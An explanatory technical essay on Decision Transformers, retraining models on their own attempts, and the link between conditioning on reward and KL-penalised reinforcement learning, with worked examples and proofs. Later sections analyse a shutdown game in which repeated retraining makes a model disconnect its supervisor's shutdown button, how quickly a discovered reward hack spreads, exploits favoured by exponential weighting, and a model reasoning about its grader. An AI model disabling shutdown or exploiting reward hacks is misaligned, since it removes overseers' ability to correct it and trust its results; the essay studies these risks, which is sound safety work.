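### The padlock experiment

A model can learn from the results of its own attempts without an expert. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, but the last five are random. The recorded experts know the whole code and need at most 15 moves.

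A small transformer trained on these games can learn the first ten digits but not the last five. It also learns that the lock opens once an expert has flipped the last switches. When it flips those switches itself, it is far too confident that it will succeed. Douglas and colleagues measured this error as the KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's prediction of success and the true probability. They then let the model play, marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and trained it further on the results. A third model learned only from random moves.

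| Model | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.28% |
| Trained further on its own attempts | 0.1773 | 17.05% |
| Trained only on random moves | not given | 0.05% |

The delusion measure would be 1.3863 for a model that assigns probability 1 to the lock opening when the true chance is one in four. Further training reduced the measure to about an eighth of that value, but the model opened hardly any more locks. It had learned to predict what its attempts were likely to achieve, but it still lacked the last five digits.

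The small improvement also reflects how the experts played. If a player flips each of the last five switches once, in order, the lock passes through only six of the 32 possible combinations, which would open it 19% of the time. Both models came close to this success rate. A player who does not know the code would need to flip some switches repeatedly to try the other combinations, but the experts never had to. Douglas and colleagues say that conditioning on success should make the retrained model search more thoroughly, because its new data include failures. The gain of less than one percentage point is weak evidence for this, although the comparison with random moves shows that the expert games were very useful.

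Douglas and colleagues also prove that retraining on real results removes this delusion. In the trading example, the model's own trades are independent of the price, so in its new records buying makes a profit half the time. A model trained on those records learns the intervention formula, even though the coming price movement is still hidden from it. The results must come from the environment, with the hidden fact drawn afresh each time. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model trained on its own unchecked text will only confirm its existing biases. Douglas and colleagues identify a related error about the model's own future actions, which retraining also affects.

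### Evidence, causes and expected return

A program that takes whichever action has the highest predicted return, which an online post called an evidential decision theorist, avoids the luck problem. In the two-option game, it predicts a return of 1 for the safe option and 0.1 for the other, so it takes the safe one. The Decision Transformer goes wrong because it picks the action that usually came before a good result instead of the action with the best average result. That error does not depend on the difference between evidential and causal reasoning.

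Hidden information can make the program choose differently from one that uses the intervention formula. Suppose the records mix informed traders, who gain 1 on every trade, with cautious people who accept a guaranteed payment of 0.5. The program predicts 1 for buying and 0.5 for the payment, so it buys. Without the traders' information, it gains 1 or loses 1 equally often and averages zero. A program that used the intervention formula would take the payment. Ortega and colleagues describe the difference in terms of observation and intervention, and their remedy corresponds to using the intervention formula in this example.

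An unmodified Decision Transformer therefore does not maximise expected return, and would not do so even if its predictions were perfect. In the three-action game, it does not reliably pursue the requested return either. ESPER and ACT bring it closer to maximising expected return by making the request represent an average result, and practice in the environment teaches it what its own actions cause. In conventional reinforcement learning, value estimates already average over luck, and an agent that learns by trial and error sees the results of actions it chose without the expert's knowledge.

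## What retraining on its own attempts turns the model into

A model that predicts the recorded players perfectly can still avoid a good action because those players usually followed it with a mistake. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its next action as if a typical recorded player would take the later ones, although it will take them itself. Training on more records of the same kind does not correct the error, but training on the results of its own play does. Enough rounds of this can turn the model into a maximiser, though what it maximises depends on how people set up the loop.

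### The three-card game

In Douglas and colleagues' example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any that starts with a diamond but includes a heart always loses.

Suppose the recorded players chose every card at random. Those who opened with a diamond needed two more to win, which happened a quarter of the time. In 800 games, the numbers would be:

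| Opening | Games | Wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond | 400 | 100 |
| Heart | 400 | 200 |

Only a third of the winners opened with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning opens with one a third of the time. It therefore plays the best opening less often than the random players did. It still wins whenever it opens with a diamond, because every winner who opened that way played two more. The model chooses this opening less often because other players who opened with a diamond didn't go on to play two more.

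This game has no hidden information, unlike the example of the trader who knew where the price was going. The model's mistake is to treat its own moves as if the players in the records had made them. In the records, an opening diamond is mostly a sign that the player is about to lose, but it isn't a sign of that when the model plays it.

Now let the model play 300 games. It opens with a diamond in 100 and wins them all, and it opens with a heart in 200 and wins 100. Half of these wins began with a diamond, so a model trained on the new games and conditioned on winning opens with a diamond half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of the diamond:

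| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded players | 1/2 | 37.5% |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 66.7% |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 75.0% |
| After two | 2/3 | 83.3% |
| After three | 4/5 | 90.0% |
| After four | 8/9 | 94.4% |

### The update in each round

Let $\pi_n(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the model in round $n$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $Q_n(s,a)$ be its chance of winning if it takes that action and then plays on as usual, and let $V_n(s)$ be its average chance of winning from that state. Bayes' rule gives the policy for the next round:

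$$\pi_{n+1}(a\mid s)=P(a\mid s,\text{win})=\pi_n(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{win}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{win}\mid s)}=\pi_n(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q_n(s,a)}{V_n(s)}$$

For example, when the model opens with a diamond half the time, $Q$ is 1 for the diamond and $V$ is 3/4, so its new probability is $\tfrac12\times 1\div\tfrac34=\tfrac23$.

This is the same formula as for a single request, except that the probabilities now come from the model's own play. The recorded players' habits count only once, at the start, but the advantage of a better action counts again in every round. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action game, conditioning alone made the model choose the good action only 50% of the time. Retraining once raises this to 99%, and retraining again raises it to 99.99%.

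The update also describes reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm that imitates its own attempts and gives each a weight proportional to its return. With returns of 0 and 1, this amounts to imitating only the wins. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove that the expected return never falls from one round to the next when rewards are positive and the model fits its data exactly. Their argument compares the old policy with one that uses the new probabilities for a single action and then continues as before:

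$$\sum_a \pi_{n+1}(a\mid s)\,Q_n(s,a)=V_n(s)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_n}[Q_n(s,a)]}{V_n(s)}$$

The gain from retraining depends on how much the attempted actions differ in value. If the model almost always takes the same action, the variance in value is small and progress is slow, even if a rare alternative is much better. Retraining can't recover an action whose probability is zero, because the model never tries it.

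### What the convergence theorem assumes

Douglas and colleagues prove that if the loop continues forever, the model converges on a policy with the highest possible chance of winning. The proof works backwards from the last move. At that move, the odds of choosing a better action over a worse one grow by the same factor in every round, so the probability of the worse one approaches zero. Once the later moves have settled, the same argument applies to the move before them.

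The theorem assumes a finite number of states, actions and steps, a fixed starting state, and an all-or-nothing reward at the end. The first policy must give every action some probability in every state. Each round of retraining must also reproduce the frequencies exactly, which would take unlimited data and a perfect fit.

Repeated retraining can remove the effect of luck even when the environment is stochastic. In Paster and colleagues' three-action game, a perfect model conditioned on a return of 1 averages −0.17. Each retraining doubles the odds of the safe action, which raises the average to 0.30 and then to 0.61.

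The recorded players still influence the result when several actions are equally good. In a game with one move, such actions keep their original proportions in every round of retraining. This does not hold in general for longer games, although Douglas and colleagues claim in their proof that it does. If two openings are optimal but the recorded players usually made mistakes after one of them, the first round of conditioning reduces that opening's share, and later rounds do not restore it. The main result still holds because both openings are optimal.

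The wins also have to be real. A commenter under *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* points out that a model gains nothing on average if it imagines whole games, including the rewards, and trains on those. The average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]=0$$

Improvement requires an environment, or something else outside the model, that determines which attempts succeeded.

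### Two rounds of tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested the loop on a transformer with 2.68 million parameters. They first trained it on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. The model then played 10,000 games against a random opponent, moving first and conditioned on winning, and trained on the results. They did this twice and repeated the whole experiment four times. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

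| Model | First player, no request | First player, asked to win | Second player, asked to win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on all games | 0.5725 | 0.7125 | 0.6150 |
| After one retraining | 0.7250 | 0.8225 | 0.6775 |
| After two | 0.7675 | 0.8325 | 0.6825 |

The model improved with each round of retraining, but the second round added only 0.01 to its score when it moved first and was asked to win. A perfect player would score close to 1 against a random opponent, so after two rounds the model was still well short of the limit in the theorem. It also improved a little when it moved second, although none of the new games trained it in that role.

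The column without a request helps locate the preference for winning. The new games come from a model that was asked to win, so a model that imitated them exactly should play just as well without being asked. This was roughly true after one retraining, when the model scored 0.725 unasked and the earlier model had scored 0.7125 when asked. After the second retraining, the model came only part of the way to matching its predecessor, scoring 0.7675 unasked against 0.8225 when asked. Retraining still moved some of the preference for winning from the operator's request into the network's weights, which weakens the argument that a retrained model's goal belongs only to the request.

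Douglas and colleagues measure incoherence by how far conditioning on a win changes the model's choices:

$$\kappa(\pi)=\sum_s D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{G}(\pi)(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(\pi)$ is the policy $\pi$ conditioned on winning. An optimal policy that the loop has reached has zero divergence, because conditioning on a win no longer changes it. In the experiment, the divergence for the first player fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. Douglas and colleagues note that their theory guarantees a decline only in the limit. Even in the exact three-card game, the divergence for the opening card rises from 0.057 to 0.059 before falling. The scores support the claim that the loop improves play, but two rounds give little evidence about whether incoherence disappears.

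### The shutdown game under repetition

In Raymond D's shutdown game, asking for a win raised the rate at which the model disconnected the supervisor's button from 1% to only 1.01%. That restraint does not survive the loop. Players who leave the button connected win 99% as often as those who disconnect it, so each round multiplies the odds of disconnecting by 1/0.99, an increase of about 1%. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after

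$$\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1/0.99)}\approx 457$$

rounds. After about 914 rounds, the model disconnects the button in 99% of games. Better play does not change the factor, provided it helps connected and disconnected players equally.

A more active supervisor shortens the process considerably:

| Connected games shut down | Rounds until the model disconnects half the time |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 4,593 |
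| 1% | 457 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 50% | 7 |

With limited data, chance would matter more than the formula at first. In 10,000 games, about 100 players would disconnect the button. The expected gain in the next round would be one game, while random variation would be about ten games. The habit could die out before it spread, or spread much sooner than expected.

Raymond D's contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning is sound for a model that trains once on existing records, but repeatedly training a model on its own successes differs from ordinary reinforcement learning mainly in speed.

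### The loop maximises the event, not the reward

The theorem concerns the probability of winning. If an operator conditions on some other event, the loop raises the probability of that event, even if expected return suffers. Take the earlier choice between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble with a 1% chance of 10. If the first players choose each option half the time, three ways of retraining give:

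| Attempts the model imitates | Gambles after one round | After two | Average return after two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those that returned 10 | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Those that returned at least 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.00 |
| All, weighted by return | 9% | 1% | 0.99 |

The first loop has met its own standard, because gambling is the only way to get 10, so more practice cannot correct it. The second loop produces the better choice here only because its threshold happens to favour the option with the higher average. If the gamble returned 1,000 instead of 10, its average return would be 10, and the second loop would still learn to avoid it, whereas weighting by return would favour it.

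*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar danger in storing mainly high-return attempts and requesting high returns. If high returns are unlikely even with the best play, and attempts to get them often lead to dead ends, the learner may miss a strategy that brings moderate returns but does better on average. When the only possible returns are 0 and 1, the same practice helps, because the data gradually fill with attempts that aimed for 1 and got it.

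### When one model learns from several requests

In Douglas and colleagues' loop, the operator always asks for a win, but upside-down reinforcement learning usually trains one model to follow many commands. It labels each attempt with the result it achieved, whatever the command was, so a failure at one task becomes a demonstration of another. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) shows that training this way can stop the model's improvement and even undo it.

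The example has two actions, A and B, and two possible outcomes, also A and B. Each action leads to its matching outcome 60% of the time and to the other outcome otherwise. The operator asks for each outcome half the time. The best policy always takes the action that matches the requested outcome and succeeds in 60% of attempts.

If the model starts with this policy, 60% of the attempts that end in outcome A used action A, and the rest were failed attempts at B. The retrained model therefore takes the matching action only 60% of the time, and its success rate falls to $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=52\%$. The next round of retraining makes no difference, because the two actions are still equally common across all the attempts.

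If the operator asked only for outcome A, the model's earlier preference for action A would carry over into the next round:

| Round | Matching action, requests mixed | Matching action, always asked for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | 60% | 77% |
| 4 | 60% | 84% |

Both columns are calculated with Bayes' rule, starting from equal use of the two actions. With mixed requests, each round starts from the average policy across all requests, which never improves, while with a single request, each round starts from the previous round's policy.

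The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. In a deterministic environment, no attempt at B ends in A by accident, and Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove that relabelling then leads to an optimal policy. They also prove, under further conditions, that the policy is close to optimal when the environment is close to deterministic. Another solution is to train only on attempts that achieved what the operator had requested. This turns the method into reward-weighted regression, which converges but learns more slowly because it discards most of the data. It also gives up the original appeal of relabelling, which was that it makes use of failed attempts.

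### The Online Decision Transformer

In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) built a practical version of the loop. They first train a Decision Transformer on existing records and then let it act. Its replay buffer, a store of recent experience for training, starts with the highest-return episodes in the records. Each new episode the model plays replaces the oldest in the buffer, and the model is then trained for 300 gradient updates before it plays the next. For the robot tasks, the buffer holds 1,000 episodes.

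During practice, the program sets the target return to twice an expert's, which is usually impossible to reach. Afterwards it replaces the target returns-to-go with the ones the model achieved, so the new episode is a correct example of actions and the returns that followed them. Without this relabelling, the model soon stopped improving.

The original robot version outputs a single action and so has little reason to try anything new. Zheng and colleagues' model outputs a probability distribution instead, and training keeps it from becoming too certain:

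$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s,\hat R)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad H[\pi_\theta]\ge\beta$$

The first part is the usual imitation loss. The constraint keeps the entropy $H$, a measure of randomness, above a minimum $\beta$ on average over a stretch of steps, so the model can act precisely at steps that require it and vary its actions more at others. Reward still does not appear in the loss. It affects learning through the labels and the choice of the first episodes in the buffer.

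After 200,000 steps of practice, the model's scores on eight robot datasets had risen by 49.7 points in total, compared with 5.6 for the value-based method IQL. IQL had started higher, and the final totals were close, at 605.0 for the model and 597.7 for IQL. A single Hopper dataset accounts for 30.6 points of the model's gain. On HalfCheetah's medium data, its score fell from 42.7 to 42.2, while a conventional algorithm that learned from scratch reached 55.7 in the same number of steps. The variance formula suggests one reason, which is that selecting among the model's attempts achieves little if they all get about the same return.

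Fine-tuning on its own attempts also changed how the model responded to the requested return. Zheng and colleagues varied the request on Hopper before and after fine-tuning. Before, the achieved return rose with the request until the request reached about 0.85 on their scale. After, the achieved return levelled off once the request reached about 0.1, so almost any request produced the same high score. They suggest that the model had concentrated on a single policy.

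The fine-tuned model ignores requests for low returns, as a reward maximiser would, but there is a simpler explanation. The buffer had filled with recent, mostly good episodes, so the model had few examples of bad play left to imitate. Whatever the reason, it now follows the requested return less closely. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned model could reasonably conclude that it was trying to score high, although every update had trained it to imitate.

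The convergence theorem does not cover this system for two reasons. The model is conditioned on a return that no attempt achieves, so its actions depend on how the network extrapolates. Its buffer also mixes attempts from many earlier versions of the model. Zheng and colleagues call convergence an open question.

Later results are mixed. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) tested the method without any earlier records and found that it did worse than simple model-based methods. Its performance fell quickly as tasks grew from 20 steps to 100, and requesting too high a return was sometimes catastrophic. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) adds conventional reinforcement learning updates to the imitation. *OnDeFog* (2026) still builds on Zheng and colleagues' design, adapting it to environments where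 some observations fail to arrive.

### How quickly one discovered hack spreads

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks hoped that retraining a model on its own attempts could improve on human performance while keeping the restraint found in human records. He conceded that deception or reward hacking might become normal for a model trained this way for long enough, but hoped that such behaviour would spread slowly enough for people to notice and penalise it. The writer gwern disputed this in the comments, arguing that one discovery could change the model's behaviour immediately.

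Marks gives the example of a model that stores its last 10,000 episodes and is conditioned on a return in the top 5% of them. By chance, it finds a hack that earns far more than any earlier episode. The top 5% contains 500 episodes, and only one is a hack. A model that now hacked every time would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should raise the probability of hacking only slightly.

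Gwern replies that the model learns how its environment works, and one example is enough to learn that a much higher return exists. Suppose returns had looked like a bell curve around 100, and then one episode has a return of 10,000. The old estimate of the distribution is clearly wrong, and a model that revised it might place the top 5% near 10,000 and aim for that. Gwern also thinks a model with a modest target could have reason to use a hack. If the hack gave it enough control, the model could hit the requested return exactly, whereas ordinary play might miss it.

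The disagreement rests on two readings of the model. Gwern's argument fits a system that looks for the most reliable way to get a given return, while Marks takes the model to be imitating past episodes with that return. He adds that a program computes the top 5% from the stored episodes, so the model's beliefs about the distribution do not set the target. Marks is right about how the loss and the buffer work, but nobody has shown that a large network generalises from a single striking example only as far as that example's frequency warrants.

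Even on Marks's reading, the spread need not be slow. Suppose that the model imitates perfectly, replaces all 10,000 episodes in each round, and can repeat the hack whenever it chooses to:

| Batch of 10,000 episodes | Episodes with the hack | Share of the top 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | 1 | 0.2% |
| First retraining | 20 | 4% |
| Second | 400 | 80% |
| Third | 8,000 | 100% |

The hack becomes 20 times as common with each batch, because the model imitates only a twentieth of its episodes, including every one that contains the hack. A reviewer who watched 500 random episodes after the first retraining would have about a 63% chance of seeing it. Two batches later, most episodes would contain it. If the model retrained after every episode, the hack would take over after roughly 3,100 episodes on average. People would have some time to intervene only if they were monitoring the episodes.

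Marks suggests keeping half the training data human. In this example, that would reduce the growth per round from a factor of 20 to 10, but it would not stop the hack, since hacks could still fill the top 500 places. Penalising the first cases would work better, because a hack with a low score would drop out of the episodes the model imitates.

The choice of target return matters more than either remedy. Zheng and colleagues request a fixed return far above anything in the buffer. If a hack achieved that return, it would be the only example of it in the buffer, and a perfect imitator asked for that return would copy the hack every time. The sudden change Gwern describes would then follow from Marks's own account of the model. Marks partly anticipates this, since he expects more trouble from schemes that strongly favour the highest returns.

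He also proposed a direct test using the Atari game Qbert, which has a known bug that gives unlimited points. Researchers could record how long an Online Decision Transformer takes to find the bug and how abruptly its play then changes. Neither Marks nor gwern reports such an experiment.

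## When conditioning on reward and optimising reward give the same policy

The return an operator requests strongly affects how an Online Decision Transformer changes with practice, and it also matters for a model trained only once. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks compares three ways of asking for high reward. The operator can name a fixed return, such as 100 points. If this target stays the same while the model improves, the system resembles a satisficer, an agent that settles for a good enough result. The operator can instead ask for a return in the top few per cent of past returns, which makes the system a quantiliser. In the third method, a program multiplies the baseline probability of each behaviour by exp(reward) and rescales the results so they sum to one. Each extra point of reward then multiplies the odds of a behaviour by about 2.7.

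### One exploit and three requests

Suppose that 90% of recorded players play in an ordinary way and score 1, 9% play skilfully and score 2, and 1% use an exploit that scores 10. Each behaviour always produces the same return, so luck plays no part. A perfect model of these records would respond as follows:

| Request | Ordinary play | Skilled play | Exploit | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
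| None | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.18 |
| A return of 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |
| The top 10% of returns | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.80 |
| Weighting by exp(reward) | 1.1% | 0.3% | 98.6% | 9.88 |

In the last row, the weights are $0.90\,e\approx2.4$, $0.09\,e^2\approx0.7$ and $0.01\,e^{10}\approx220.3$, so the exploit gets 220.3 parts out of 223.4.

The fixed request avoids the exploit only because it is for exactly 2. A request for at least 2 would cover the same episodes as the top 10%, and a request for 10 would select the exploit every time, so the operator has to know roughly what honest play can score. A quantiliser doesn't need this knowledge, and it limits the damage because sampling from the top 10% makes any behaviour at most ten times as likely as before. Exponential weighting made the exploit almost 100 times as likely, and it could increase the probability of a rarer, higher-scoring exploit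 by a far larger factor. Marks is most interested in the quantiliser and more nervous about exponential weighting, because it seems to him much closer to an optimiser.

The quantiliser's limit applies to whole episodes. A commenter warns that a series of actions can be abnormal even if each action is normal for a person. Suppose the exploit takes three actions in a row, each of which 1% of players would choose, so that a recorded player completes it once in a million episodes. Sampling from the top 10% of episodes raises this to at most once in 100,000. If the program instead sampled from the top 10% of actions at each step, each action could become ten times as likely, and the exploit could occur once in 1,000 episodes.

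Exponential weighting also depends on the units of reward, so researchers usually divide the reward by a constant $\beta$ first. In the example, the exploit's share is 98.6% with $\beta=1$, 46% with $\beta=2$ and 5.7% with $\beta=5$. A very large $\beta$ leaves the baseline almost unchanged, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives a reward maximiser.

### The proof that exponential weighting maximises penalised reward

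Exponential weighting connects conditioning with reinforcement learning because it gives the policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the baseline probability of a trajectory $\tau$, and $R(\tau)$ its return. For any other policy $\pi$, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

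The exponentially weighted policy is

$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the return gives

$$R(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}+\beta\log Z$$

Putting this into $J$ makes the terms in $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_\tau\pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi^*(\tau)}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

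The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar proof and notes that the result was already known.

The numbers from the example confirm it. With $\beta=1$, the policies score:

| Policy | Average return | KL divergence from baseline | Return minus divergence |
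| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Request for 2 | 2.00 | 2.41 | −0.41 |
| Top 10% | 2.80 | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Exponential weighting | 9.88 | 4.47 | 5.41 |
| Exploit every time | 10.00 | 4.61 | 5.39 |

Exponential weighting is a form of conditioning. Imagine an inspector who watches a million recorded episodes and approves each with probability $e^{R-10}$. The inspector approves all 10,000 exploits, about 30 of the 90,000 skilled episodes and about 111 of the 900,000 ordinary ones. A model conditioned on approval uses the exploit 98.6% of the time, as before.

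Conversely, conditioning on any event $E$ gives the policy that maximises the average of $\log P(E\mid\tau)$ minus the KL divergence from the baseline. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) derives this for a language model conditioned on positive feedback. A model asked for a return of 2 is therefore also optimal for a strange reward, which is zero for episodes that return 2 and minus infinity for all others.

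In general, conditioning on a high return and maximising return with a KL penalty optimise different rewards. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action game, for example, requesting a payoff of 1 makes the model choose the good action half the time. Penalised reinforcement learning on the expected payoff gives the same result only if $\beta$ is about 0.21. The learned policy chooses the good action 99.5% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 2.6% with $\beta=1$.

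The two methods agree most closely on tasks with a checker that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. A model perfectly conditioned on acceptance gives only correct answers, so no policy can score higher. It also keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, and penalised reinforcement learning approaches the same policy as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

The equivalence is weak evidence about goals, because one can construct a suitable reward for almost any policy. A policy that only does things the baseline sometimes does is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Calling a system an optimiser is informative only if one names the reward in advance.

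### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses the equivalence to reinterpret how developers train language models on human feedback. The paper treats the original model as a prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence that the reward $r$ provides about each response. The ideal fine-tuned model is the posterior, the distribution that results from updating the prior on this evidence.

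They first consider training without a KL penalty. If one response has the highest reward, the optimal policy produces only that response, so a model trained to avoid offensive text could end up repeating one inoffensive sentence. They call this distribution collapse and point out that even a perfect reward function and perfect exploration would not prevent it. Researchers had already seen reward training reduce fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

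Korbak and colleagues then compare methods and find that maximising reward without a KL penalty causes collapse, while generative distributional control, which fits a model to a target distribution without maximising reward, gives results comparable to reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that matching a distribution explains the success of training on human feedback, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for it. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise describes such fine-tuning as "essentially a Bayesian inference problem".

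The interpretation is useful in practice because it separates the choice of which distribution the model should match from the choice of how to approximate it. Either choice can cause a failure. In the example with the exploit, a model that uses the exploit 98.6% of the time has matched its target perfectly, so the fault lies in the target. The example also shows that a KL penalty preserves variety only when the differences in reward are small compared with $\beta$.

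Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not yet explain some experimental results. Other researchers had found that during training on human feedback, reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The ideal policies do have this property in a simple case. If rewards under the baseline follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, exponential weighting raises the average reward by

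$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

But this formula compares ideal policies for different values of $\beta$, whereas the experiments tracked one model through training with one setting. The match in shape is encouraging but doesn't explain why a partly trained model should resemble an ideal one with a larger $\beta$.

### Optimism about chance events

The proof assumes that a policy can give any probability to any trajectory, but in a game with chance events, a policy controls only its own actions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains what goes wrong if we ignore this limit.

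Levine's framework, control as inference, adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ to each step, meaning that the step was optimal. Its probability is

$$P(\mathcal{O}_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$$

where all rewards are zero or negative, which one can arrange by subtracting the highest reward. To find a policy, one assumes that every step was optimal and infers the actions. This is the inspector from the earlier example, applied at each step.

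In a deterministic environment, the resulting policy maximises reward plus entropy, or randomness. Maximising entropy is the same as applying a KL penalty with a baseline that chooses every action equally often. With chance events, the inference values an action as

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state $s'$. The exponential gives a very good outcome far more weight than its probability justifies, so one small chance of a high reward can outweigh many likely bad outcomes. In effect, the calculation assumes that the agent can influence its luck. Levine corrects this by keeping the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change. The value of an action then uses the ordinary average:

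$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$$

The difference is large in the earlier choice between a safe payoff of 1 and a gamble with a 1% chance of 10, if the recorded players chose each equally often:

| $\beta$ | Gambles when the inference also covers luck | Gambles with luck held fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 46.6% | 45.5% |
| 1 | 98.8% | 28.9% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.01% |

With $\beta=1$, the optimistic calculation treats the gamble as if it won 99.6% of the time. The luck problem in Decision Transformers has the same cause. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on the policy's choices gives the right-hand column, because it averages over the outcomes of each action using their true probabilities.

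The optimistic calculation is easy to carry out with a Decision Transformer that also predicts returns. Marks describes a program that first samples a return, favouring high ones exponentially, and then samples behaviour conditioned on that return. Lee and colleagues' multi-game model does this at every step, with $\beta$ equal to a tenth of the range of returns. If its predictions were exact, the probability of each action would be

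$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s,a\big]$$

where $R$ is the return-to-go. Ben Edelman suggested this formula to Marks, and a commenter pointed out that it has the optimism Levine describes. It should do little harm in Atari games, where chance has a small role.

Chance also matters little when a language model writes a single response, because the model's output is the final text. Conditioning on reward and optimising reward can still give different policies if the grader is inconsistent, or if the model uses tools or talks to people whose replies it cannot predict.

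*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) raises another objection to Levine's framework. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn to control an unknown system, but the formulas above treat the system's probabilities as known. They therefore assign no value to an action whose only benefit is what the agent learns from it. The paper proposes a modified framework called K-learning, which is related to Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, an agent acts on a random guess about how the environment works and revises its guesses as it learns.

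### Differences that remain in practice

The equivalence describes the ideal final policy, which training may never reach. Suppose the exploit scores 30 and only one player in a billion uses it. With $\beta=1$, the ideal policy would use it 99.97% of the time. But if the exploit's probability stayed near the baseline during training, a reinforcement learning run of a million episodes would have only about a 0.1% chance of trying it. A million recorded episodes would probably not contain it either, so a Decision Transformer conditioned on a score of 30 would have to extrapolate.

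Developers also often stop training before it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. In the experiments it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score at the same distance, but not the true reward that the score was meant to measure.

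The two kinds of training also err differently when a network cannot represent the ideal policy exactly. Supervised training on samples from the target distribution minimises $D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which heavily penalises leaving out any good response. Penalised reinforcement learning minimises $D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which heavily penalises producing responses that the target excludes. A limited network therefore tends to produce some responses outside the target after supervised training, and to miss some good ones after reinforcement learning. In Schmidhuber's example of two paths around an obstacle, reinforcement learning would tend to settle on one path instead of averaging them.

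Two networks that give the same response to every training prompt may still differ on other prompts. An operator can ask a Decision Transformer for a return of 1 instead of 10 and get ordinary play. A policy fine-tuned to maximise penalised reward normally doesn't allow this. The networks may also reach the same probabilities by different computations. Reading reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference therefore doesn't rule out a model that reasons about its grader, as the late checkpoints of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied seem to do.

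### Variety and exploitation of human raters

In December 2022, Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, argued that conditioning was better than reinforcement learning from human feedback for the language models of the time. His version puts a human rating before each training text and trains the model to predict the text. A user then enters a high rating before the model begins its answer.

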